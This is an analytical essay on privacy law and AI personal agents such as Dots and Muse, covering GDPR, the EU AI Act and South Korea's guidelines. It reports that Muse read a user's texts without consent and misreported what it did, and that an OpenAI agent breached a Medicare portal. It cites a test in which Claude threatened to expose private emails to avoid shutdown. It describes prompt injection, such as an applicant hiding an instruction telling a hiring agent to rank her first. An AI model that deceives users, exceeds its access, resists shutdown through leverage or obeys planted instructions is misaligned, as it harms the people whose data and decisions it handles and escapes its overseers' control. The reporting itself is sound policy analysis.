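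Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data drawn from private message services through an agent or a similar personalised tool. The regulator told them that such training seriously intrudes on the private lives of users and non-users and breaks the GDPR. They then committed not to train on private communications. The regulator did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot tell which products were involved or check whether a particular company is keeping its commitment.

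The position on health data is less settled. The GDPR treats health data, like data on religion and sexual orientation, as a "special category" that organisations may use only under stricter conditions. The regulator told the companies not to train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several agreed not to use it, but the talks continue.

All these commitments concern training. The regulator has not ruled on whether an agent may read, summarise and remember an email from the user's friend, because it and its European counterparts are still assessing the other problems that agents raise. But it noted that people who write to an agent's user are likely to know nothing about the agent.

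Stopping the training first makes sense because a company can delete a stored summary but cannot reliably remove an email that a model has memorized. The safeguards for public posts would not have worked here either. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, Meta notified Europeans before training on their public posts, improved its objection form and gave people time to make their posts private. Someone who emails a friend gets no such notice, and her message was already private.

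It is also unclear whether the commitment covers summaries of private messages. OpenAI's terms for connected Google accounts, which predate its newest agents, allow training on text in ChatGPT's answers unless the user opts out, and a summary of a friend's email would be part of an answer. If a company took "private communications" to mean only the original messages, it could keep its promise and still train on the summary. OpenAI's terms only illustrate the difference between messages and summaries, since nobody outside the talks knows what each company promised.

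### Dots and Muse

OpenAI and Meta both launched personal agents in September 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026), its Japanese version *dots のご紹介* (2026), OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), Meta's launch announcement (2026), and Sheasha's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026).

| | Dots (OpenAI) | Muse (Meta) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts it can use | More than 4,000 apps | Email, calendar, Instagram, Facebook and others; it can write its own connections to more |
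| Where it works | A cloud computer for each dot | A cloud computer for each user, which also stores data and login details |
| What it remembers | The user's preferences and ways of thinking | Whatever matters to the user, including facts about friends |
| What it does unasked | Works around the clock and looks for ways to help | Keeps working after the user closes the app, and makes suggestions |
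| Limits | The user decides what it may do alone; a separate check runs before it acts | It asks before sending email or buying; a separate program approves everything it sends to the internet |

Muse is free for most purposes and was open only to adults in the United States at launch (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It had 4 million users in early October, according to TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026). On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). OpenAI first offered its Dots personal agents on its more expensive plans, then opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*).

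A connected mailbox can expose more people than its owner expects. ChatGPT's existing link to Outlook covers shared and delegated mailboxes, according to OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT*, so one employee could give it access to a mailbox that several colleagues use. OpenAI advised users of an earlier agent to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything". Running an always-on agent that looks for ways to help is close to making such a request permanently.

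Meta designed Muse assuming that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. The part that reads mail runs in an isolated area of the cloud computer and never handles the user's real passwords. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a planted instruction that works against a single user. Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta, admits that when staff let Muse run unattended on their own inboxes, it "didn’t always work out as planned".

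Within three weeks of the launch, Meta was adding clearer warnings because an outside researcher had found a flaw that put sensitive data at risk, according to The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026). TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* describes how Muse read a writer's texts without consent and then gave a false account of what it was doing. One writer's experience can't show how often this happens among millions of users.

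### A friend's email about an illness

Suppose a friend emails a Muse user to say that she has multiple sclerosis and has not yet told her employer. Muse copies the email from the mail host to the user's cloud computer. It then sends some text to the language model, which runs elsewhere, and gives the user a one-line summary.

TIME read Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in its file browser, and found that every hour Muse updates pages about the user and the people who appear in chats, messages and emails it has read, including people who don't use Muse. The pages record how the user and each contact met, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. Each night Muse also analyses the day's conversations with the user. Meta did not dispute these findings.

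The friend's illness could therefore end up on a page about her that she has never seen. Muse might use that page to help her, for instance by picking a restaurant with step-free access for a birthday dinner, but it might also harm her by mentioning her illness in a draft invitation to the whole group. In tests, current agents often overshare like this even when nobody is attacking them.

In a milder example from Meta, Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner party invitations. But a dietary restriction can reveal coeliac disease or a religion, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data indirectly revealing sensitive facts get the same protection as the facts themselves.

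If the friend later asks, the user can tell Muse to forget her illness. The original message may stay visible in the chat, though, and TIME found that Muse has instructions not to mention this to the user. Muse also sends general lessons, such as when its nudges work best, from users' machines to Meta, with instructions to remove names and other identifying details first. A lesson about nudges probably reveals nothing about the friend, but her protection depends on a model's judgement of what identifies her.

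She can hardly avoid this by not using an agent herself. Ten million accounts is about one for every 30 adults in the US and Canada. If a quarter of those users connected their mail, that would be one adult in 120, and someone who writes to 100 people would have a 57% chance that Muse reads her messages to at least one of them. The quarter is a guess. Users are also not spread evenly, so the risk is higher in some circles than in others.

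### Her rights in Europe

The GDPR protects the friend as much as the user, but most of its duties fall on a controller, and it is not obvious who the controller is. The user is probably exempt, because the law does not cover purely personal activities. That exemption does not extend to companies that supply the tools. A company could still argue that it is only a processor acting on the user's instructions, in which case nobody would owe the friend notice.

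That argument looks weak for a product that works like Muse. Meta decided that Muse should update a page about each contact every hour, and most users probably don't know that it does. A company that makes such choices looks like a controller, at least for the pages.

A controller that obtains someone's personal data from another person normally has to tell her within a month. If telling everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can publish the information instead. A company whose agent has 10 million users with 100 correspondents each would have to send a billion notices, many of them to the same people. It would almost certainly rely on the exception, and a correspondent who did not know that an agent was reading her mail would have to find a general web page about it.

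Health data also require a specific legal ground. The obvious one is the friend's explicit consent, which the user cannot give for her. But a strict consent requirement would stop any agent from opening a mailbox, since nearly every mailbox contains a mention of somebody's illness. It would also rule out ordinary mail hosts, which have stored and indexed such messages for decades without being expected to get the sender's consent.

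A better rule would probably distinguish keeping a message for its recipient from building a record about its sender. A mail host only keeps the message. If a friend emails about her illness and an agent files that on a page about her, the agent has created a new record, and it is hard to see which exception would allow a company to do that without asking her. An agent that summarised the email once and kept nothing would be much closer to the mail host.

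She may also have the right to see the data, have it erased and object to its use. To exercise these rights, she has to know about the agent, and the company has to find her data on other people's machines. Meta plans to introduce a version of Muse in which only the user holds the encryption key. Meta could then not read the page about the friend or delete it at her request. On balance she would be better off with the encryption, because few people in her position will ever send a request, and a company cannot misuse or hand over what it cannot read.

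Where she lives matters too. If she lives in France and the user is American, Meta might argue that European law does not apply to Muse. She could reply that the GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and an hourly page about her friendships looks a lot like monitoring.

### Her rights in the United States

American law protects the friend much less. The US has no general federal privacy law, and the federal wiretap law allows an outsider to read a message when one party to it consents. The law on stored messages also lets a recipient authorise access to their own mail. A user can therefore usually authorise an agent to read the friend's messages by connecting the mailbox. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, applies to clinics, insurers and their contractors, not to a consumer's agent.

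Some states are stricter, including California, whose wiretap law requires everyone's consent before an outsider reads a message in transit. In 2013 a federal judge in California let people without Gmail accounts pursue claims that Google had scanned their emails to Gmail users, and she declined to find that they had consented just by sending them. An agent that fetches mail after delivery may escape that law. California's consumer privacy law lets residents ask a company what it holds about them, but the right to deletion covers only what the company collected from the person who asks, so people could not use it to delete a mention of their illness that the company found in a friend's mailbox.

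AI companies often rely on their users' consent. In a lawsuit over the alleged disclosure of a ChatGPT user's prompts, OpenAI argued that she had consented by accepting the privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). A company could not use that argument against a friend whose messages a user's agent reads, because the friend accepted no policy. But this helps the friend only if some law required the friend's consent.

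The usual remedy for training, an opt-out, is also available only to the user. The Irish regulator reminded people in its statement that they can opt out of training. In ChatGPT, that means turning off a setting that is on by default. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports complaints from users who found the setting on again after an update or a change of plan. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Either way, the friend has no setting to change. The European commitments not to train on private messages protect her better than an opt-out, because they apply without her doing anything or knowing that an agent is involved.

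### An agent on the user's own computer

A user who distrusts Meta or OpenAI could run an agent at home. The software exists, and even Meta released a model for local use in August 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*). But the model may still run elsewhere when the agent program runs at home. In the oversharing tests described earlier, the open-source program OpenClaw used Claude Opus 5, whose weights nobody can download. That set-up sends the text of each email the agent reads to a remote server.

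| | Agent in a company's cloud | Agent at home, remote model | Agent and model at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the friend's email besides the user | The mail host and the agent's company | The mail host and the model's provider | The mail host |
| Could a company train on it? | Yes, unless a promise or law prevents it | Depends on the provider's terms | No |
| Could a planted instruction send it out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
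| Could the agent tell the wrong person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whom the friend can ask to delete it | The company, if it can find the data | The provider, for its logs | Only the user |

When the model runs at the user's home, no company can train on the agent's notes, sell them in a bankruptcy or receive a court order to preserve them. This is a real gain for the friend whose messages the agent reads, but a smaller one if the user's mailbox is with Google or Microsoft, because the original email stays on their servers.

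Running the model locally does not remove the risks that come from broad access. An agent that reads mail and uses the web still meets all the conditions for data theft. It can also leak private information during an ordinary errand. If the user asks a local agent to send the friend flowers, it types her name and address into a shop's website. It may also add a card that mentions her diagnosis, which would give the shop a record of her illness.

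Running an agent locally can even make these risks worse. Meta's separate program checks everything Muse sends to the internet, but someone who sets up an agent at home has to build such checks and install every fix themselves.

The friend also has no company to hold to account. She can ask the user to delete the notes, which may work better than writing to Meta, but asking will not help if the two have fallen out.

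A careful user could get most of the benefits and avoid most of the risks by letting a local agent read mail but blocking its access to the web. The agent could still summarise and search messages, but it could not run errands such as ordering flowers, and few people who bought it for errands will accept that for long.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

Agents can also affect people when nobody they know uses one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI launched Dots three months later. Medicare covers nearly everyone living in Australia, and those people had not connected their records to any agent or accepted any terms from OpenAI.

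The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct effects minor. The case is therefore poor evidence that agents are already seriously harming patients, but much better evidence of a gap in reporting, because the government did not learn of the breach until September.

Breach-notification laws are badly suited to cases where an agent gets into someone else's system. They generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach once it becomes aware of it, but the company running the agent may be the first to find out, or the only one. A better rule would require that company to tell the system's owner within days, even if it never held the data and thinks the effects were minor.

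Such a rule would work only if the company logged what its agents did. If the agent ran on someone's home computer, the only evidence would be on that computer, and its owner might prefer not to report it. Keeping logs usually counts against a provider on privacy grounds, but here it would protect the people whose records the agent reached.

### What regulators have asked for so far

The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, reviews its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. According to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026), the regulator expected more cases involving agents. The regulator's December statement followed within ten weeks. Talks got the training plans dropped quickly, while a formal investigation might have taken years. But without a formal investigation,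 the public has no published decision to cite against a company that goes back on its word.

Britain's regulator, the ICO, stresses that organisations remain responsible for personal information when they use agents. It distinguishes limits on what an agent may do, such as a cap on purchases made without permission, from limits on what information it can reach, such as restricting it to specific internal information for a task.

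Much of the protection in Dots and Muse comes from limits on actions. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, which protects the user's money and reputation. This approval step doesn't cover the page on the friend's illness, because Muse writes it without sending anything to anyone. In *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, Privacy International raised this problem about an earlier OpenAI agent, asking what happens to "your family’s data" when an agent reads a calendar and mailbox.

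Limiting what the agent can read would help the friend more. Most errands that companies advertise, such as booking travel, paying bills and returning goods, need only messages from businesses. An agent could read those by default and read a private individual's messages only after the user allows it for that person. Ordinary software could enforce the limit in the connection to the mailbox, before any text reaches the model, so a planted instruction could not override it.

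The filter would make mistakes, because a friend may write from a work address and a small clinic may write from a private one. It would also keep the agent from handling the dinner-party example unless the user first allowed mail from the guests. That is a modest drawback, and choosing a friend by name gives the user a natural occasion to ask whether the friend minds.

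## The EU AI Act, which sorts systems by use

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems with particular uses. A program that ranks job applicants faces those duties even on a laptop with no internet connection. For hiring, the Act is a single-category rule, because an employer's duties have the same wording wherever the program runs. An agent that reads its owner's private mail does not face the heaviest duties merely because of what it reads.

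### How the Act assigns duties

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not mention where a system runs, who can read its data or how long it keeps that data. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the full definition.

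The Act bans a few practices, and it generally requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with a machine. Most of its detailed requirements cover only high-risk systems. Some are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and others have a use listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

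The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. People who use AI only for personal purposes have no deployer duties.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers must document the model, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses a "systemic risk", they must also test for large-scale dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations.

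Free and open-source releases get exemptions, each with limits.

| What someone releases | What the exemption removes | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complete AI system | The whole Act | None for high-risk systems, banned practices or systems with transparency duties |
| A general-purpose model with public weights | The duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it | None for models with systemic risk |
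| Tools and components | The duty to sign an agreement with the maker of a high-risk system that uses them | Does not cover general-purpose models |

A developer that publishes a model's weights may have no general duty to explain the model to the companies that build on it, yet may need a written agreement with each company that uses it to build a hiring tool. It is hard to see how the developer could sign agreements with thousands of strangers who downloaded the weights.

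The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore buy an applicant-ranking program in November 2027 and use it for years without these protections. A hosted service that its developer keeps redesigning would lose the exemption sooner than an unchanged copy on the employer's own computer.

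### One ranking tool, run in four ways

Suppose the clinic in the earlier examples advertises for a receptionist in 2028 and receives 200 applications. A new tool uses a language model to score each applicant from 0 to 100, and a manager interviews the top ten. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The Act excuses some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but not those that profile people, and this tool almost certainly profiles the applicants.

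| | Local model | API with ZDR | Consumer chat app | Agent that looks up applicants online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the applications | The clinic | The clinic, and the model's provider while it answers | The clinic and the chat company, which stores them | The clinic and the agent's company; websites may receive names |
| Extra personal data collected | None | None | None | Posts, photos and friends' comments |
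| Must a competent person oversee the tool? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the clinic tell applicants about it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the clinic keep logs under its control for six months? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out these duties and several others. The clinic must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the tool works. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk, it must stop using the tool and report the problem. If the clinic controls the input, it must make sure the input is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

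That last duty is much harder to meet with the agent. An applicant's online profile may show that she is pregnant or goes to a particular church, neither of which is relevant to a job answering a clinic's phone. The Act therefore limits what a hiring agent may use, but only through a general test of relevance.

The clinic's role also depends on who builds the tool. If it buys a finished ranking program, the vendor is the provider. A clinic that builds its own tool on an open-weight model or an API is both provider and deployer, so it must manage risks, write technical documentation and assess whether the tool complies. The Act lets small organisations simplify the documentation.

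The consumer app's status is less clear. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which *Regulating AI Agents* summarises, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer does not count if other materials suggest such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the chat company has properly excluded hiring and the manager pastes in the applications anyway, the clinic has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, probably without realising it.

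These burdens depend on who assembled the tool, which has little to do with who can see the applications. A clinic that builds a local tool to keep applications private takes on far more paperwork than one that sends every application to a vendor's hosted service.

### What the logs must contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the main logging rule, which is that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

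None of the three articles mentions prompts. Article 12 lists what the log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and that list includes the input data that led to a match. An employer can reasonably argue that lawmakers would have required input data elsewhere if they had wanted it. But the log must make the system traceable to a degree that suits the system's purpose, and nobody can trace why a model gave an applicant 40 points without the text the model read.

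The clinic could address both arguments by logging which text the model read without copying that text into the log. Each entry could hold the time, the application number, the model's version, the instructions, the score, any change the manager made and a hash of the application. The clinic would keep the application in its recruitment files for as long as it keeps the log, since a hash is useless without the text it identifies.

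Many organisations will probably record more. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging input and output data, and a cautious lawyer may give the same advice. The July amendments provide for Commission guidelines on these articles, which could settle whether logging full text is necessary.

The clinic can meet the logging duty under a ZDR contract, because its software can write an entry before and after each API call while the model's provider keeps nothing. But the duty creates a store of data that a strict no-retention system would not have. For this vacancy, the smaller log would have 200 short entries, and a full-text log would add a second copy of 200 CVs. The clinic, which already holds the applications, would hold either log.

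With the consumer app, the chat company stores the applications, yet the clinic has no dependable log, because the history is in the manager's account and the manager can delete it.

An agent produces far more to record. If it opens a dozen pages for each applicant, the log gains 2,400 entries. Even a list of web addresses can be sensitive, because an entry showing that the agent opened someone's page in a cancer support group suggests an illness even if the log doesn't include the page's text.

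### Why the people judged need a record

Suppose 80 of the 200 applicants have a gap in their employment, and none of them gets an interview. If the ranking ignored gaps, that would happen by chance about once in 190 times. The result could still have an innocent explanation, since those applicants might also have less experience. But many people with gaps have been ill or have raised children, so the clinic should find out why none of them got an interview.

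The clinic could spot the pattern from the applications alone, but not its cause. With the log, it could tell whether the model gave these applicants low scores, whether the model's instructions mentioned gaps, or whether the manager passed over people the model had ranked highly. The manager could blame the software if there were no log.

Rejected applicants have rights that depend on such information. The Act lets people ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A ranking of job applicants may also count as one if a manager always interviews the top ten.

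Running the tool again is a poor substitute for a log, because a language model may score the same application differently each time and the provider may have retired the version the clinic used. If the clinic runs the model locally, it can keep the exact weights and settings and test a year later how the model scores the same application with the gap removed.

### The case for ignoring architecture

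Hiring shows why many lawmakers prefer rules that ignore architecture. An applicant rejected because a model misread her CV is no better off if the model ran on a server that nobody else could reach. The most private of the four arrangements could also be the most unfair, for instance if the clinic used an old local model that gave lower scores to applicants with foreign names.

She also cannot know how the clinic set up its software. If her rights depended on that, she would have to find out before she could tell whether she had a complaint.

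Vendors could also evade the rules if local models were exempt. A vendor could offer its hosted tool as a download, or run it in a cloud account in the customer's name and call it local. Such categories can shift quickly. In 2026, providers began to apply the term "zero data retention" to systems in which the customer keeps a 30-day log. A rule based on use is harder to avoid, because an employer can quickly change where its tool is hosted but still has to select among applicants to hire someone.

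Use-based rules also last longer. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before language-model agents were in wide use, yet *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that most such agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system. A list of hosting types from 2021 would probably have omitted an always-on agent with its own cloud computer. Updating such a list is slow. The EU needed opinions from several of its bodies and votes in Parliament and the Council even to postpone some deadlines and make other adjustments.

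Finally, a single set of duties is easier to learn and enforce. An inspector who knows nothing about servers can check whether a clinic told applicants about the tool.

This case for use-based rules is convincing for unfair decisions but much weaker for privacy. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that rules work better the more precisely lawmakers identify a harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. The Act's hiring rules do this for unfair decisions, because the tool's maker and the employer can test and correct the ranking. When people's data leak while an AI system is in use, the best-placed actor is whoever stores the text or controls the agent's tools, and who that is depends on the architecture.

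A rule can also be durable and still take architecture into account. The July amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, also covers a system not intended to make such images if they are a foreseeable result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the European Union's explanatory text, a provider that controls its system through a website could track misuse, and what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, including whether it was open-source. The duty is the same for everyone, but because the measures that satisfy it vary, a developer about to publish weights cannot be sure in advance which safeguards a regulator will accept.

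### How the GDPR takes account of architecture

The Act leaves the GDPR in force, so the clinic has to comply with both. The GDPR never mentions language models or hosting, but several of its duties require different things under the four arrangements.

The distinction between controllers and processors makes legal duties depend on how a system is run. As with the referral letter, the clinic needs a contract with the API provider but normally none for an isolated server.

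Article 25, on protection by design and by default, requires a controller to build safeguards into a system both when choosing it and while running it, and to use only the data it needs unless someone deliberately changes the settings. The clinic would therefore struggle to justify an agent that searches for every applicant's online profile by default. Article 32 also requires stronger security when an agent can read and send more.

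A controller must complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis, before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. The law's examples include systematic and extensive evaluation of people by software that leads to significant decisions. Evaluating applicants for one job may not be extensive enough, but a clinic chain that ranked thousands of applicants would almost certainly need an assessment in all four arrangements.

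The contents of the assessment would differ, though. For the local model, it would concentrate on who can log in and when the clinic deletes files. For the API, it would cover the ZDR contract, the features the contract excludes and the country where the servers are. For the agent, it would have to cover prompt injection, since an applicant could hide an instruction in her own web page telling the agent to rank her first. If a serious risk remained, the clinic would have to consult the regulator before starting. The AI Act requires the clinic to use the information supplied by the tool's provider when it does this assessment.

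The weakness of these duties is that each depends on someone's judgement of what is appropriate or necessary. The anonymity test for models also depends on judgement, as well as on how the developer releases them. Large companies employ specialists to make such judgements, while a small clinic may copy a template. Controllers rarely publish their assessments, so a patient or an applicant usually cannot check whether one exists.

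### How Ireland's regulator applies it

Ireland supervises many of the largest technology companies, so its experience is the best evidence of how these duties work in practice. In its September 2026 report on AI, the Data Protection Commission describes a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", in which companies voluntarily discuss products with its staff before launch so that they can build data protection into the design while changes are still easy to make.

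Ireland's Data Protection Commission discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. By May 2026, AI accounted for 25% of its dealings with controllers, and 79% of those AI dealings concerned generative AI.

The report's observations on AI cover transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. None of these headings concerns where a model runs, but architecture can still matter under them, for example when a regulator considers how much of a mailbox an agent needs to read. In similar talks, several companies gave up plans to train models on private messages.

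Woollacott reports that the regulator had secured significant improvements in compliance. This is the regulator's own assessment, and outsiders can hardly check it. It is plausible, though, because a company can change a design more easily before it has millions of users.

This kind of supervision works only where a company brings a product to the regulator. A clinic that downloads an open-weight model and writes its own ranking tool has no product launch to discuss with one, and no regulator could review every such tool in advance. The 180 products averaged 36 a year. For home-made tools, the GDPR works mainly through the organisation's own assessment and complaints after something has gone wrong.

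### Where agents fit the Act badly

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act rests on three assumptions that agents break: that a regulator can tell where a system begins and ends when its provider puts it into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that it is obvious who is responsible for each duty. An agent gains abilities whenever its user connects another tool, and the company that trained the model cannot foresee every combination of tools.

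If the clinic lets its local ranking tool search the web, the model's weights stay the same, but the tool starts sending applicants' names outside the clinic, and strangers can plant instructions in the web pages it reads. The tool's original documentation would then be out of date. The clinic might need to reassess the tool, depending on whether the change affects the tool's compliance or intended purpose.

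The paper also criticises the Act's performance standards. High-risk systems must be accurate, which assumes that each task has a correct answer. That suits image recognition, but not an agent that allocates scarce housing help by weighing need against local priorities. Ranking job applicants has the same problem, since managers disagree about who is best.

Its evidence that agents behave unpredictably includes 2025 tests by Anthropic. In one, Claude had access to the emails of an invented company and learned that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information from the emails unless they cancelled the shutdown. In another, Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money, partly because employees talked it into large discounts. Newer models may do better, but the email test shows how an agent with a lawful reason to read a mailbox can use private facts for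 something the mailbox's owner never intended.

On privacy, the paper finds that the Act does not adequately protect contextual integrity, the principle that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. For example, an applicant who posts about her divorce for friends has not shared it with an employer, but an agent that works across personal and professional accounts can easily carry that fact from one to the other. The high failure rates in the oversharing tests described earlier suggest that this is a practical problem.

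The rules for general-purpose models fill little of this gap. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers of systemic-risk models to test them with tools attached, as they would work inside an agent. But the four risks that every such developer must assess are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, though a leak of one clinic's letters would probably not count as one.

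Most of the paper's analysis concerns agents that use a systemic-risk model and also qualify as high-risk systems, so its criticisms apply to the agents that the Act covers best. Many agents fall outside the high-risk category. If the clinic's mail agent only handles correspondence, its use is probably not listed in Annex III, even though it reads psychiatric referrals and can send them to strangers. The clinic would then have no duty under the Act to log what the agent does or assign someone competent to oversee it, but it would have both duties for a program that ranks receptionists on an isolated laptop.

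## South Korea's guidelines, which sort systems by how they are run

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), published guidelines on generative AI on 6 August 2025. They sort systems by how an organisation obtains and runs its model, whereas the AI Act sorts them by purpose. Six months earlier, DeepSeek had suspended new downloads of its app in Korea on the PIPC's advice.

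### Three routes to a model

Companies had told the PIPC that they could not work out how the Personal Information Protection Act applied to language models, according to GRC Report's *South Korea’s Privacy Regulator Steps In to Bring Order*. The PIPC drafted the guidelines with outside experts in the first half of 2025. The guidelines are mainly for businesses that build on commercial services such as ChatGPT or adapt open-source models, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI*.

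The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Baker McKenzie expects the PIPC to measure companies against them when it investigates leaks. At the time, a company with inadequate security could face a penalty of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The firm also calls compliance an "affirmative defense", a ground on which a company could escape a penalty. A non-binding text can hardly guarantee that, and law firms sell compliance advice, but a company that followed the regulator's recommendations would surely be better placed than one that ignored them.

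The guidelines divide an AI project into four stages: setting its purpose, choosing a strategy, training and development, and running the finished system. At the strategy stage, an organization chooses between three routes, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. These routes match Barberá's three service models.

| Route | What the organisation does | What the PIPC advises |
| --- | --- | --- |
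| LLM as a service | Sends prompts to a provider's model, usually through an API | Get a business licence that rules out retention and retraining |
| Off-the-shelf model | Downloads an open-weight model and may train it further | Check where the training data came from and whether the developer used them lawfully; install security fixes promptly |
| Self-developed model | Trains its own model | Manage the risks from the first training run to monitoring after release |

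For sensitive data, the PIPC recommends business APIs that by default neither retain data nor train on it. For the clinic's referral letters, that means a zero data retention (ZDR) contract, subject to the provider's exceptions.

The guidelines also recommend some measures for every route. Developers should delete or disguise resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and card numbers before training. Organisations should control access to their systems, filter inputs and outputs, and involve their chief privacy officer from the start.

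The advice on the API route mainly protects the patient whose details are in the prompt, while the advice on downloaded models also protects people whose data was used in training, such as the man who once described his epilepsy on a forum. The PIPC accepts that a developer may rely on its "legitimate interests" to train on public posts like his, if it adds safeguards.

A clinic can do little to check how a developer gathered its data, and Hamburg's regulator doubts that organisations can prove large models were trained lawfully. The clinic can confirm that its model file matches the one on the developer's official page, read the developer's account of its data, and look for rulings against the developer. Installing software fixes is easier and probably does more good. If fixes come out at random times and the clinic updates its software every 90 days, the average delay in installing a fix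 is 45 days. Monthly updates reduce it to 15 days.

The routes are a poor measure of exposure. A consumer chat app and a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract both count as LLM as a service, but only the app's provider builds up an archive of chats. The category doesn't distinguish these two cases, though the PIPC's recommendation to choose a no-retention API does.

### Data that never leave the device

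On 24 April 2026 the PIPC revised its guidance on writing privacy policies, partly because more apps now run AI on the phone itself. A company that stores any personal data on a server must write a policy, even if some functions run on the device, according to Asia Business Daily's *Privacy Policies to Become Simpler and More Specific*. If the data stay on the device and the app sends nothing to an outside server, the PIPC only recommends that the company tell users so and explain when the app deletes the data.

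This is the clearest case of a privacy rule that depends on where software runs. It is also easy to apply, because a company knows whether it has a server with personal data on it. But it treats an app that stores only a login email address like one that stores every conversation. Only the text of their privacy policies differs. An appendix on generative AI asks companies to list any prompts, voice recordings, attachments and answers they collect or store, disclose whether they train on them, and explain how users can refuse.

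The two cases also leave out an app that sends a note to a server, which answers without storing anything, as under a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract or with Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Although nothing is stored, the note has left the phone. The company would be wise to write a policy anyway, since deleting data quickly is still a way of handling it.

### Public bodies, sorted by use

In July 2026 the PIPC published a guide for public institutions that sorts AI systems into three types by use. In the guide, the PIPC advises against what its announcement calls "one-size-fits-all measures" (PIPC, 2026).

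| Type of use | Examples | Main concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisting simple work | Summaries, chatbots that answer enquiries | Clear rules on permitted uses, staff training, filters on inputs and outputs |
| Combining information, analysing it and making recommendations | A system linked to several databases | Use beyond the original purpose, excessive inferences about people, who may access what |
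| Selecting people and making decisions | Choosing who receives a benefit, detecting risks | Whether AI is needed at all, accuracy, bias, and people's rights to object and get an explanation or a review |

The two schemes most likely exist because they are meant for different decisions. The 2025 routes help a company planning a product choose where to get a model. A welfare office has to decide what the model may do to citizens, and, as with hiring, a wrong decision does the same harm wherever the program runs.

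The PIPC had already sorted AI by use in an earlier risk-management model. As Shin & Kim describe it, a company first identifies the type of AI and its use, then identifies, measures and reduces the risks. The model also took account of how a system is run, since the PIPC asked companies that use open-source models or other firms' APIs to settle at the planning stage who is responsible for what.

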